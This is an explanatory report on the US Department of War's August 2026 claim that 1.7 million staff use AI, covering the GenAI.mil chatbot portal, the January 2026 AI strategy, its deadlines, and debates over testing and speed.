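# The Pentagon's claim that 1.7 million staff use AI

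## What did Emil Michael say?

On 26 August 2026 Emil Michael, the US Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, said that about 1.7 million people in the Department of War now use artificial intelligence (AI), up from fewer than 70,000. The department, which went by the name Department of Defense until September 2025, runs the American armed forces. Michael's claim rests mainly on GenAI.mil, a website the department opened on 9 December 2025 to let its staff use commercial chatbots at work.

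Michael was speaking at a policy event hosted by Breitbart News, a conservative news site. Matt Boyle, the site's Washington bureau chief, had asked about the department's progress on its January 2026 strategy for speeding up its use of AI. The strategy divides the work into warfighting, intelligence and enterprise. "Enterprise" is the department's word for running the organisation, such as managing personnel, contracts and supply.

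Michael put the workforce at three and a half million people. He said fewer than 70,000 of them had been using AI because it "just wasn't accessible", and that the number had risen to 1.7 million in six to eight months. He called this "step one".

The timing roughly fits, since by 26 August GenAI.mil had been open for eight and a half months and the strategy was about seven and a half months old. By Michael's numbers, the rise is at least twenty-four-fold, though the starting figure is slightly uncertain because in May he had put it at about 80,000.

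### Available for fighting, or used for fighting?

Breitbart hosted the event and is also the source for Michael's words. Its summary of his answer goes further than the words it quotes. According to the summary, 1.7 million people use AI for enterprise, intelligence and warfighting. In the quoted answer, Michael said the department had made AI available for those three purposes. He then said it was only now teaching people to use AI for fighting and intelligence.

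Those claims differ because headquarters can make a tool available for a purpose in a day, by opening a website and sending a memo, but staff may not then use it for that purpose. Michael's remark about teaching implies that many people had yet to learn how to use it for intelligence and fighting. On this reading, "step one" means getting people to open the tool, and showing them how to do more with it comes next. The summary's reading is strange because it would mean the department was only starting to teach something that 1.7 million people already did.

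A reader who sees Breitbart's summary without context will probably picture 1.7 million people using AI in war, and nothing Michael said supports that. Breitbart may have meant only that the 1.7 million people do all three kinds of work with AI between them. In that loose sense, the summary would hold even if only a few thousand of them ever used AI for intelligence.

The three headings also predate the 1.7 million figure. *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale* (Vincent, 2025), published the day before GenAI.mil opened, described Michael's plan to supply commercial AI to users in three categories. The Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy* lists warfighting, intelligence and enterprise operations as the strategy's three "pillars". So when Boyle asked about the strategy, Michael answered in the strategy's own terms, as one would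 expect from an official reporting on a plan. His answer doesn't show how the 1.7 million divide among the headings.

Michael had used the same three-level division in May, on a panel at a special operations convention in Tampa. The Department of War's *Senior DOW Tech Official Says Department AI Use Up 1,775%* (2026) reports that he called the warfighting level the most important and described it as "embedding" AI into the department's systems so that troops could be faster and more precise. Soldiers use this kind of AI through their equipment rather than by logging in to a website, so a count of people with chatbot accounts could miss it altogether.

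Other officials treated the wide use of AI in fighting as still to come. In written testimony for the House Armed Services Committee in May, Stanley (2026) cited Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, as proof that AI works in a real conflict. Stanley said the open question was "how it can be scaled to over three million users", and three months later Michael was still talking about teaching.

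The department itself gave 1.7 million as the number of GenAI.mil users when it added two more chatbots to the site on 31 August, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. Officials class the site under enterprise, so the number belongs mainly to the office-work part of the strategy. Some of those users surely work in intelligence or in combat units, and some of what they type in must relate to those jobs, but Michael did not say how much.

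He also did not define "use", so the 1.7 million could include both someone who tried a chatbot once in December and someone who opens it every morning.

### The official behind the number

Michael came to the Pentagon from business and is best known as a former executive of Uber, the ride-hailing company. Before Uber, he was a White House fellow under President Barack Obama and a special assistant to Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense. While at Uber, according to ArcaMax, he also sat on the Defense Business Board, a panel of outsiders who advise the department on management. He later ran DPCM Capital, a company set up to raise money on the stock market and then merge with another business. In 2024 he gave $1 million to MAGA Inc., the political action committee that supports President Donald Trump, having given $2,700 to Hillary Clinton years earlier.

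The Senate Armed Services Committee held Emil Michael's confirmation hearing on 27 March 2025 (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*), and he became under secretary around the middle of that year. In that post he heads the office in charge of the department's research and development of new technology. He is also the department's chief technology officer. His office took over authority for AI in August 2025, which is why a question about the AI strategy went to him.

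The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026) says Michael is responsible for leading the department's AI effort. He is therefore well placed to know the number, but he also has good reason to present it well, because it measures his own programme. None of this suggests that he made it up, and the department repeated the same figure within the week. That repetition is not independent confirmation, however, because both statements came from the same institution and gave the same count.

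A second office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO, which refers to both the person and the office), runs the AI and data systems that the whole department shares. According to Stanley's testimony, its task under the strategy is to bring AI into warfighting, enterprise and intelligence work. Much of this work is routine. For example, in June 2026 the CDAO (2026) announced that it was moving the search functions of GAMECHANGER, a tool for finding passages in the department's policies, to GenAI.mil, which it described as the department's "official enterprise artificial intelligence platform".

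### Two names for one department

Some articles call Michael Under Secretary of Defense and others call him Under Secretary of War. Both titles refer to the same job. They differ because the department currently has two names, which do not have equal standing in law.

The War Department dates from 1789. In 1947 Congress turned it into the Department of the Army and placed the services under a new body, which became the Department of Defense in 1949. On 5 September 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14347, which partly restored the old name. EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law* explains that the order permits "Department of War" and "Secretary of War" as secondary titles for certain uses within the executive branch. The name "Department of Defense" remains in statutes until Congress changes it.

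On 22 July 2026 the House voted 216 to 212 for an annual defence bill that would write the new name into law. That is very close for a bill that usually draws support from both parties, although the Associated Press' *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026) attributes the split mainly to spending, social policy and an elections bill that Republican leaders had attached. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own version, with a similar clause, by 18 votes to 9. In late October the department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, was still urging lawmakers to keep the renaming in the final text. Spending bills still use the older name, as in the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), dated 15 November.

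One practical objection to the name change is its cost. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a limited change would cost about $10 million, and that a change by statute could cost hundreds of millions, depending on how the department carried it out.

"The Pentagon", strictly the headquarters building in Virginia, is everyday shorthand for the department under either name.

### Three million people, or three and a half

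Michael's workforce figure of three and a half million is on the high side. At a panel in May, he cited 1.5 million users out of 3 million, and the department's account of the panel puts the workforce at "more than 3 million". Quiroz-Gutierrez also gives 3 million, describing them as military members and civilians.

The military part consists of full-time troops, plus reservists and National Guard members, who mostly serve part-time. The civilians are government employees, whose jobs range from repairing ships to auditing contracts. Contractors work for private companies, often in the same offices and on the same networks as government staff, and officials include them in some totals but not others. Michael did not explain the difference between 3 million and 3.5 million, which could come from adding some contractors or from generous rounding.

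The 1.7 million users are just under half of the department if it has 3.5 million people, and 57 percent if it has 3 million. Whether most of the department uses AI therefore depends on which official total is used. If the users include contractors and the workforce total does not, even the 57 percent figure is too high.

### What "AI" means in the claim

Michael was almost certainly talking about generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code in answer to a written request. With a chatbot such as ChatGPT, a supply sergeant might paste in a forty-page regulation and ask which parts apply to fuel storage. A starting figure below 70,000 only makes sense if Michael meant something narrower than AI in general, which the department was using long before 2025. It started Project Maven, an effort to bring machine learning into military work, in 2017, and ordinary office software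 had used machine learning for years to do things like filter junk mail. On a broad definition, nearly everyone with a department computer was already a user.

Every chatbot runs on a model, the trained system that generates its responses. People in the industry call the most capable models of the day frontier models. Models lose that label as better ones come out, and a frontier model of early 2025 was well behind the best models by the end of 2026. This matters for Michael's remark about access because the strategy's promise to staff was access to frontier models, the kind that companies sell to their commercial customers.

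Michael's number does not separate people who ask a chatbot questions from people who give whole tasks to an agent. An agent is a model set up to carry out a task with several steps, often with access to files or other software. A chatbot asked for a summary writes one and stops, while an agent might open a folder of maintenance reports, pull out every engine failure, build a table and draft a memo, choosing each step based on the one before. Mistakes matter more with an agent because it can act on an error before anyone has read it.

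### Which network the user is on

Access also depends on which network a person is using. The department keeps separate networks for information of different sensitivity, and people cannot use a tool on one network until somebody installs and approves it there, even if it is already available on another.

Most staff spend their day on the unclassified network. It carries email, routine documents and "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but which staff may not freely share, such as medical records and companies' bids for contracts. A second network carries information classified up to secret, the grade for information whose release could be expected to do "serious damage" to national security. Top-secret information, whose release could be expected to do "exceptionally grave damage", has its own network, where much of the most sensitive intelligence work happens. Users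 of either classified network need a security clearance and a computer connected to it.

The department uses Impact Levels to set how sensitive the data in a cloud service (software that runs in a company's data centre) may be. Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information and level 6 covers secret information. When the department added ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, to GenAI.mil, it cleared them for level 5, so staff may give them a draft contract but not a secret report.

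The department has separately allowed commercial models in classified settings. Until the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only one allowed on its classified network, according to the Washington Examiner. On 1 May the department announced agreements with other companies, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, for classified use. Michael gave a single total for the department and did not break it down by network.

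## What does the January 2026 AI strategy order?

The AI strategy that Boyle asked Michael about is a six-page memorandum from Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, to senior officials and commanders. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) is dated 9 January 2026. The department released it on 12 January, when Hegseth spoke about it at the Texas headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company.

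Hegseth's central order is for the department to become an "AI-first" warfighting force "across all components, from front to back". He explains on the last page that this means rebuilding tasks the way staff would have designed them if today's AI had existed at the time. Adding AI to the way people already work does not meet the standard.

Suppose a maintenance unit writes a weekly report on its broken trucks. If a sergeant drafts the report with a chatbot, the unit has added AI to an old routine. An AI-first unit might drop the report and let the commander use AI to query the repair records directly. If all 1.7 million users were only adding AI to old routines, the department would still be far from what Hegseth ordered.

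### Seven projects, one deadline

Hegseth gives each of the strategy's three areas "pace-setting projects" to show the rest of the department how fast it should move.

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Pair elite combat units with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | Develop AI agents that help commanders manage a battle, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
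| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Build better AI simulations of combat, and improve them faster |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into new weapons in "hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Use AI to change how the department deters adversaries |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Give three million staff direct access to leading AI models, at all classification levels |
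| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | Write a playbook for building and deploying agents quickly and securely in office work |

Each of the seven projects had to hold a first demonstration within six months, by 9 July 2026. Someone from the organisation that would eventually use the project's product had to take part.

Swarm Forge is largely about drones. The CDAO wrote in a call for proposals on Tradewinds, its contracting site, that the United States lacks the stock and the doctrine to use cheap robots in large numbers. The purpose of Project Grant is much less clear. Hegseth wants deterrence to move from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". He doesn't explain what that means, but it is probably using AI to estimate how an adversary will react to a move, such as sending a ship, and adjusting the next move accordingly.

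Each project has a single leader, who works with a sponsoring organisation and demonstrates progress every month to Michael and the Deputy Secretary of War, the department's second-ranking official. Every military department, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow the same model. The CDAO ranks those projects by speed and impact. The U.S. Navy has since published its own strategy for an "AI-first" fleet.

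GenAI.mil had been open for a month when Hegseth committed the department to the strategy in a memorandum dated 9 January. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public-sector business, told reporters that the site gained a million users in that first month, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). The strategy therefore cannot explain most of the growth that Michael reported, although it made the site an official part of a larger plan.

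The strategy also gave officials a reason to count users. Hegseth told the CDAO to create measures of "AI system usage and mission impact" and said they should be the main basis for deciding which AI tools to fund or drop. Usage is much easier to measure than mission impact, since a website records its own log-ins. Measuring mission impact requires finding out whether AI made a contract better or a repair quicker.

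### Computing power, data and staff

Large AI models need data centres full of specialised chips, and Hegseth ordered more of this capacity "from datacenters to the edge", meaning all the way out to units in the field. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, gave Congress the details in May. He described a three-tier plan called the AI Arsenal:

- National centres would each draw at least 100 megawatts, roughly what 80,000 American homes use on average, and would train large models on classified data.
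- Regional centres of 10 megawatts or more would adapt models to local needs, such as understanding the dialects in intercepted speech.
- Portable units of up to one megawatt would travel with troops and keep working when cut off from any network.

New data centres take years to build, so the department is also using companies' existing capacity. Stanley pointed out that commercial sites can become targets, as when Iran aimed drones and missiles at data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

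People building AI tools need access to the department's data as well as computing power. To provide it, Hegseth mostly enforced the department's existing rules on sharing data, known as the "DoD Data Decrees". A May 2021 memorandum had already required each part of the department to keep a catalogue of the data it holds and how others can access it. Hegseth gave them 30 days to hand over current catalogues, with equivalent treatment for intelligence data. He had to repeat the order after more than four years, which suggests that compliance had been patchy.

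The order also makes it harder to refuse the CDAO's requests for data. The CDAO may direct the release of any of the department's data to users who have the right security clearance and a "valid purpose", within security guidelines. An office that denies a CDAO request must justify the denial to Michael within seven days, and Michael can fix the problem or take it to the deputy secretary. If the CDAO wanted Air Force repair records for a tool that predicts engine failures, the Air Force would have to explain why it should withhold them, and could no longer easily block the request by ignoring it. The rule covers only requests from the CDAO, so it doesn't help a captain whose own command refuses to share a spreadsheet.

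Hegseth called data hoarding "a national security risk" in his January speech (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). A second memorandum of 9 January dealt with Advana, the department's main system for analysing data. According to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, the department split Advana into three: a War Data Platform to supply data to AI agents and other software, a separate system for financial audits, and a team to sort out the existing applications.

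Hegseth ordered the department to use special hiring and pay powers, which let it recruit faster and offer more than the normal civil-service scale. Each part of the department had 60 days to submit a plan for hiring and training AI specialists. Some of this effort had to make up for recent losses. Vincent reported that the CDAO had lost senior leaders and technical employees during the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce, and that by December 2025 Michael was setting aside time on what he called "recruiting Tuesdays" to contact candidates.

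### The power to waive rules

Hegseth told Michael to set up a "Barrier Removal Board", which he called a "barrier removal SWAT team" in his speech. The board meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements", which come from the department's own directives and manuals rather than from laws passed by Congress. For example, if an internal directive requires a six-month trial before a program goes onto a network, the board can shorten the trial or drop it. If a law requires the trial, the department has to hold it or ask Congress to change the law.

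The possible "blockers" include rules on data sharing, contracting, hiring, testing and certification. They also include the Authorization to Operate, the formal approval that software needs before it can run on a department network. Hegseth wants more "reciprocity" in these approvals, so that one office can accept another's clearance of a piece of software without repeating the work.

Hegseth's wording gives the board power to cut duplicate security reviews and to waive tests that nobody else has run. Waiving those tests is riskier, because a duplicate review adds little safety if the first one was sound. He told officials to treat risk trade-offs and other "subjective questions as if we were at war".

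### New models within 30 days

Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told the CDAO to arrange deliveries with AI companies so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. This ability is to be a "primary procurement criterion" when the department buys models.

Hegseth ordered arrangements that would let the department install every new model within a month, and a preference for suppliers that can manage it. He did not order the department to install every model that quickly. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) treats this as a flat requirement and attributes a similar one-month mandate to an order President Trump signed on 5 June. That order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), contains no such mandate. It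 gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their buying processes so that they could adopt the most advanced models rapidly.

### Who is accountable

Michael has a central role in the plan. A third memorandum of 9 January made him the department's only chief technology officer and abolished several committees that had jointly steered innovation, according to Holland & Knight. The department created the CDAO, which carries out much of the plan, in 2022 by merging several older technology teams. The CDAO first reported to the deputy secretary, but the August 2025 reorganisation moved it one level down, into Michael's office.

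Some analysts warned that the move would bury AI inside a research organisation. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting second-in-command, disagreed in an interview for Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He said the move had made AI more prominent and freed his office from chores such as running its own business office. The strategy's prominence supports him, although an official is unlikely to criticise his own boss's reorganisation.

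Mapes oversees the seven projects day to day, and the CDAO lists a separate deputy for each of the three areas. The service chiefs and combatant commanders each had to appoint an "AI Integration Lead". The Joint Staff, the military headquarters staff in the Pentagon, chooses a senior officer or official to report to Hegseth every quarter on how the services are working AI into their plans for fighting. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

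Michael's organisation now delivers the tools, designs the measures of success, hears disputes over data and runs the board that waives the rules. This makes responsibility clear and can speed up decisions. But if GenAI.mil had many users and little effect, the people who built it would be best placed to notice. The monthly reports go to Michael and the deputy secretary, with no requirement to publish them.

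### What changed from the 2023 strategy

The department's previous plan, its Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy, came out on 2 November 2023 under President Joe Biden. The CDAO wrote it to replace a 2018 AI strategy and a 2020 data strategy, according to Defense and Munitions' *DOD releases AI adoption strategy* (2023). The plan, like Hegseth's, aimed for speed. The Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* presented it as a way to "accelerate the adoption" of advanced AI, and *The New Iron Triangle*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the plan made speed one of its top priorities and mentioned responsibility only a few times. The 2023 plan also relied on good data and constant user feedback, both of which Hegseth kept. His version differs mainly by pushing harder, with named projects, deadlines counted in days and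 a board that can waive rules. It is also much more hostile to earlier Responsible AI policy, which it addresses under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

### Which deadlines did the department meet?

The public evidence is thin, partly because most of the orders produce internal paperwork.

| Order | Due in 2026 | Result known by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name at least three follow-on projects in each service, command and agency | 8 February | Some were under way by May; unclear whether everyone complied |
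| Hand data catalogues to the CDAO | 8 February | Unclear |
| Submit AI hiring and training plans | 10 March | Unclear |
| Set benchmarks for the objectivity of models | 9 April | Unclear |
| Put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services | 8 July | Eight companies had accepted similar terms by May; unclear for the rest |
| Hold first demonstrations of all seven projects | 9 July | Disputed |

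Stanley told Congress in May that the CDAO had launched all seven projects and that follow-on efforts had begun. He also said his office could now award some contracts in as little as 45 days, down from years. The Washington Examiner reported that the eight companies agreed to "lawful operational use" of their technology when they signed deals for classified work.

Kane and Chaudhry overstated the case when they wrote in August that the department had missed the July deadline for demonstrations and had made no statement on where the projects stood. GenAI.mil had been in daily use since December, which surely counts as a demonstration. In January, troops in Florida sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026). The CDAO then chose 25 companies for a second Swarm Forge event, planned for 22 to 26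 June, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (2026). The department also announced Agent Network in June and named the three regional commands that would try it first, though the announcement doesn't show that anything worked.

Kane and Chaudhry's claim is better supported for the other projects. One of the few public signs of activity on Open Arsenal and Enterprise Agents is a four-day programming event in San Diego in June, which the CDAO (2026) advertised as support for both. There is even less public evidence of activity on Ender's Foundry and Project Grant. The department may have demonstrated these projects privately, particularly where the work is secret, so the fairest conclusion is that it met the deadline for some projects but has not shown that it did so for all.

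The Pentagon has done worse on the 30-day goal for new models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro became generally available on GenAI.mil in April, eight weeks after commercial customers got it. Staff had been able to use a preview version for several weeks before that, so the delay looks shorter if previews count. Hegseth had also promised in January that Grok would join the site "later this month". It arrived on 31 August, seven months late, together with ChatGPT. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still offering staff version 5.4 of its model, with the newer 5.6 to come "soon". Google was therefore still the site's only supplier of frontier models when Michael spoke on 26 August.

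### The argument over speed

Hegseth sees military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future, and concludes that "speed wins". Companies release better models every few months. If the department takes a year to approve one, its troops will always use last year's technology, while an adversary with quicker procedures may have newer models. Michael made the same case when the strategy came out, in the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*: "Speed defines victory in the AI era".

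Drawing on his experience, Stanley told Congress that before Project Maven, the department kept troops at a distance from the engineers and too often received systems that were out of date on arrival or solved the wrong problem. Maven's engineers sat with the analysts who watched drone video and built tools around how those analysts worked. On this view, developers find out what is wrong with a tool by giving it to users early, while it is still imperfect.

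Shyam Sankar, a Palantir executive, wrote a piece for the Hudson Institute that blamed the delays on thousands of "invisible" internal rules and praised the Barrier Removal Board as the remedy. Palantir makes the Maven Smart System and stands to gain from faster buying. Still, he has a point that delay does harm, which is easy to overlook because there is no inquiry when a useful tool arrives late.

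Hegseth goes further, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend, though in an office memorandum it could also mean agreement between departments. The memorandum applies this rule both to chatbots that summarise regulations and to software that helps choose targets. If he meant alignment in the researchers' sense, the rule is sensible enough for the chatbots but alarming for the targeting software.

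Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers deserved to go, but they object that the department has not built the capacity to test what it now adopts so quickly. Older military AI did one job and stayed the same after testing, whereas companies keep replacing generative models, so a test in January may reveal little about the model staff use in March. Faster updates therefore require more testing, but the board can waive it. The department's office for Responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts in February, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

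They add that poor testing can defeat the purpose of moving fast, because some users will trust a fluent answer too much and others will give up on a tool after it fails in ways nobody warned them about. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models made up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Companies have since replaced those models, but the wide variation between them is a reason to test each one.

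The Nation (2026) predicted that the strategy's haste would lead to flawed weapons, exorbitant prices and a faster arms race. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) questioned whether the military can bring about such a transformation soon, especially in physical systems such as drones.

Kane and Chaudhry warned on 18 August that without more testing, training and infrastructure, AI would stay confined to "a handful of early-adopter offices". Eight days later Michael announced 1.7 million users. The warning already looks wrong about chatbots, because people need little more than a log-in to start using one. It could still prove right about Hegseth's harder order to rebuild the department's work around AI.

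## What is GenAI.mil and how does it work?

The department created GenAI.mil by buying access to commercial models instead of building a rival to ChatGPT. It arranged for separate government versions of the models and put them behind one log-in. The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a team in Michael's organisation, led the work. Network specialists at Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts helped launch the site, according to Lane in *Hanscom-based Cyber and Networks division key to AI innovation*.

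### One request from start to finish

Suppose a contracting officer at a naval base needs a pier repaired and has drafted a statement of work, the document that tells a contractor what to do. The officer wants to know whether the draft leaves out anything the department's rules require.

Staff can reach GenAI.mil only from the department's unclassified network and only with a common access card, according to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025). Troops, civilian employees and many contractors use this identity card, which contains a chip, to enter buildings and log on to computers. Requiring the card keeps outsiders off the site and lets the department, in principle, link each request to a person.

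Next the officer picks a model. A defence official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for "text-based work", though this was a personal preference and not a test result. The officer follows it, choosing ChatGPT to check the draft, and uploads the file. A green banner at the top of the site reminds users what they may share.

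The officer then types a question, such as "Which required sections are missing from this draft?" The site sends the question and the relevant text to the model, which runs in a data centre and returns an answer, perhaps that the draft lacks an inspection schedule and a safety plan.

Users are told on the site to double-check everything it gives them, so the officer's last step should be to open the regulation and look up both items. If one of them is made up, the Navy could pay for work that nobody needed. Even if both are real, the officer has signed an incomplete document if the model left out a third.

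### What Impact Level 5 permits

All three of the site's chatbots hold Level 5, the highest authorisation for sensitive unclassified data, according to DefenseScoop. So the officer can upload the draft to the site but could not properly paste it into the public version of ChatGPT.

The Level 5 grade applies to the system, and users face further restrictions on what they may enter. Level 5 covers medical records, but the Navy bars its staff from entering health information or personally identifiable information into GenAI.mil, Military Times reported. A clerk who had heard only that the site was "cleared for CUI" (controlled unclassified information) could easily upload a sailor's file without realizing that the Navy forbids it.

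eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* pointed out that the approval covers the system and the information it may handle. The grade doesn't measure whether the answers are right, so a model could pass every security test and still misread the regulation on piers.

### Where the data goes

Google Cloud (2025) says it processes the department's data in a "software-defined sovereign cloud". Google separates this data from other customers' data mainly with software controls, such as encryption and access limits, and doesn't need a separate building. Google's Karen Dahut told Nextgov that this approach lets Google get its commercial software approved faster than competitors.

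Dahut was promoting her own product, but her argument is plausible, because a company that maintains one version of its cloud has less to rebuild and retest when a new model comes out. The drawback is that the separation can fail if the software is flawed or someone misconfigures it.

OpenAI runs its version in "authorized government cloud infrastructure", according to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), and says the data stays isolated there.

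Staff also want to know whether the companies will train future models on what they type. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) described this as a major early concern among the Pentagon's technology and security officials. A model trained on a draft contract might later reproduce part of it for a stranger. Google promises never to train its public models on the department's data, and OpenAI makes the same promise for its "public or commercial models". Both promises, read strictly, would allow the companies to use the data to train models solely for government use, though there is no sign that either company does so. When the Department of War launched Grok, it announced the security grade but made no comparable promise about training.

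A promise not to train on requests does not guarantee that they will be deleted. GenAI.mil saves conversations, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026), which lists "persistent chat histories" among its functions. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) reports that service members asked who could see their questions, and that some wanted clear guidance on what the system logs and how long it keeps those records. Michael's office did not answer DefenseScoop's detailed questions before publication.

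### Chat, documents and the web

Chat is the simplest function. The user types a request, the model generates a reply from patterns learned in training, and the user can ask for changes. This works well for shortening an email, because the request contains all the necessary information. It works less well for a question about a particular regulation, because the training data may have contained an old version of the text or none, and the model can produce a reply that sounds confident in either case.

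Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, reduces this problem by giving the model something to read first. A typical system works like this:

1. Software splits the documents into short passages.
2. It converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers.
3. When a user asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and finds the passages whose numbers are closest.
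4. It gives those passages to the model along with the question, and the model writes an answer from them.

This is like giving someone the relevant pages of a manual before asking them a question, and it does not permanently change the model.

The documents can be the user's own uploads or a shared library. GAMECHANGER, the policy search tool whose contents are moving to GenAI.mil, holds more than 50,000 documents, according to the CDAO. Retrieval can pick out the few passages about repairing piers, which is necessary because no model could usefully read every document for each question. Step 3 is the weak point, because if the software picks a rule that the department has since replaced, the model may quote it perfectly and still give the wrong answer.

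Web search applies the same idea to pages from the internet. In CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), officials said that connecting Gemini to Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", which are fluent statements with no basis in fact. A defence official disagreed, telling DefenseScoop that Gemini drew on stored web content by default, that few users would know to turn this off, and that the result was "catastrophic for accuracy in any context".

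The official has a point about rules, because a web page is a poor substitute for the regulation itself, but "catastrophic" is too strong. With the web sources off, the model relies on its training data, much of which also came from the web and none of which comes with a citation. Gemini reportedly marks the material it takes from web sources, so a reader can at least see where a claim came from. The contracting officer would do best to upload the current regulation and turn the web sources off.

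For bigger questions there is "deep research", which Hegseth mentioned in his launch email. Tools of this kind break a question into parts, run many searches, read the results, search again to fill the gaps and write a long report with sources. The officer might ask how other ports protect steel piles from corrosion. The report can save a lot of searching, but it may cite dozens of sources, and few people will check them all.

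Google has since added image generation and an application programming interface (API), which lets programmers connect their own software to the models. Silas Schaeffer, a contractor who works on military training, tried both in the spring of 2026 for DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*. The image tool failed "a noticeable portion of the time", and frequent connection errors with the API frustrated some developers.

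The more mundane problems Schaeffer described probably affected more people. The site could analyse a PDF of survey results but could not turn them into a spreadsheet file, so users had to copy the text and build the spreadsheet themselves. Users could also save old conversations, but the model could not refer to them in new ones. In January, Rugge and Schaeffer had already complained in *A first look at GenAI.mil* that users had to upload the same files again for every new query.

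The August additions may help with some of this because ChatGPT and Grok both offer "projects", workspaces that usually keep a task's files, instructions and chats together.

### Building an agent without writing code

On 10 March 2026 the department added Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets staff build their own agents. Users describe the job in ordinary language, upload reference documents and set the agent's instructions. 9to5Google reported that the tool came with eight ready-made agents.

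Google's examples were modest. In *Gemini for Government*, Kelly (2026) suggested agents that draft award submissions or break a large project into a checklist. The department's were more ambitious. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon says employees can create their own 'custom AI assistants'* (2026), Michael's office said analysts could turn sensitive images into memos and financial managers could "build apps to analyze financial data".

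Schaeffer built an agent that wrote a brief every morning on personnel recovery, the military's term for getting back people who are missing or cut off. The agent had no access to the department's email, so it could not send the brief to anyone, including Schaeffer. It also could not reach the department's shared files on SharePoint, a Microsoft system. Schaeffer had to add colleagues one at a time before they could use the agent. If a job exceeded the amount of text the model could handle at once, the agent stopped until someone told it to continue.

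Schaeffer concluded that the tool was largely a "customizable chatbot builder". This suggests that many of the site's agents are closer to saved instructions than to software that carries out a job by itself. An official said at a conference covered by Nextgov that staff had built more than 100,000 agents by April, and the CDAO wrote of "hundreds of thousands" within the site's first six months. Those totals are less impressive if many of the agents are this simple, and three versions of the same email helper may well have been counted as three agents.

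The restrictions do limit the harm an agent's errors can cause. An agent without access to email, for example, can't send a wrong order to an entire command. Google Cloud says its goal is for staff to build agents that "connect securely to existing systems", and errors will do more harm once agents have those connections.

Agents also make it harder to change suppliers. The Department of War said that adding Grok would eliminate "vendor lock", meaning dependence on one company. That is fair for chat, since a user who dislikes one model's answer can ask another. But Google made Agent Designer to work with Gemini, while ChatGPT has custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot with a user's instructions and files built in, and Grok has reusable "playbooks". A unit that has organised its reporting around a Gemini agent would probably have to rebuild the agent to change suppliers.

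### Why ChatGPT and Grok arrived late

The department always meant the site to have several suppliers. At launch, its menu indicated that Grok, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude were coming soon.

| Chatbot | Formal announcement | Expected | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | 9 December 2025 | At launch | 9 December 2025 |
| Grok for Government | 22 December 2025 | Early 2026 | 31 August 2026 |
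| ChatGPT Mil | 9 February 2026 | Early July 2026, by a June estimate | 31 August 2026 |

The two later additions came five days after Michael gave his figure of 1.7 million, so they can't have contributed to it. Some press coverage suggests Grok was available earlier. In February, for example, Breaking Defense described it as already on the site, apparently mistaking the December agreement with xAI, as Musk's AI company was then called, for a launch.

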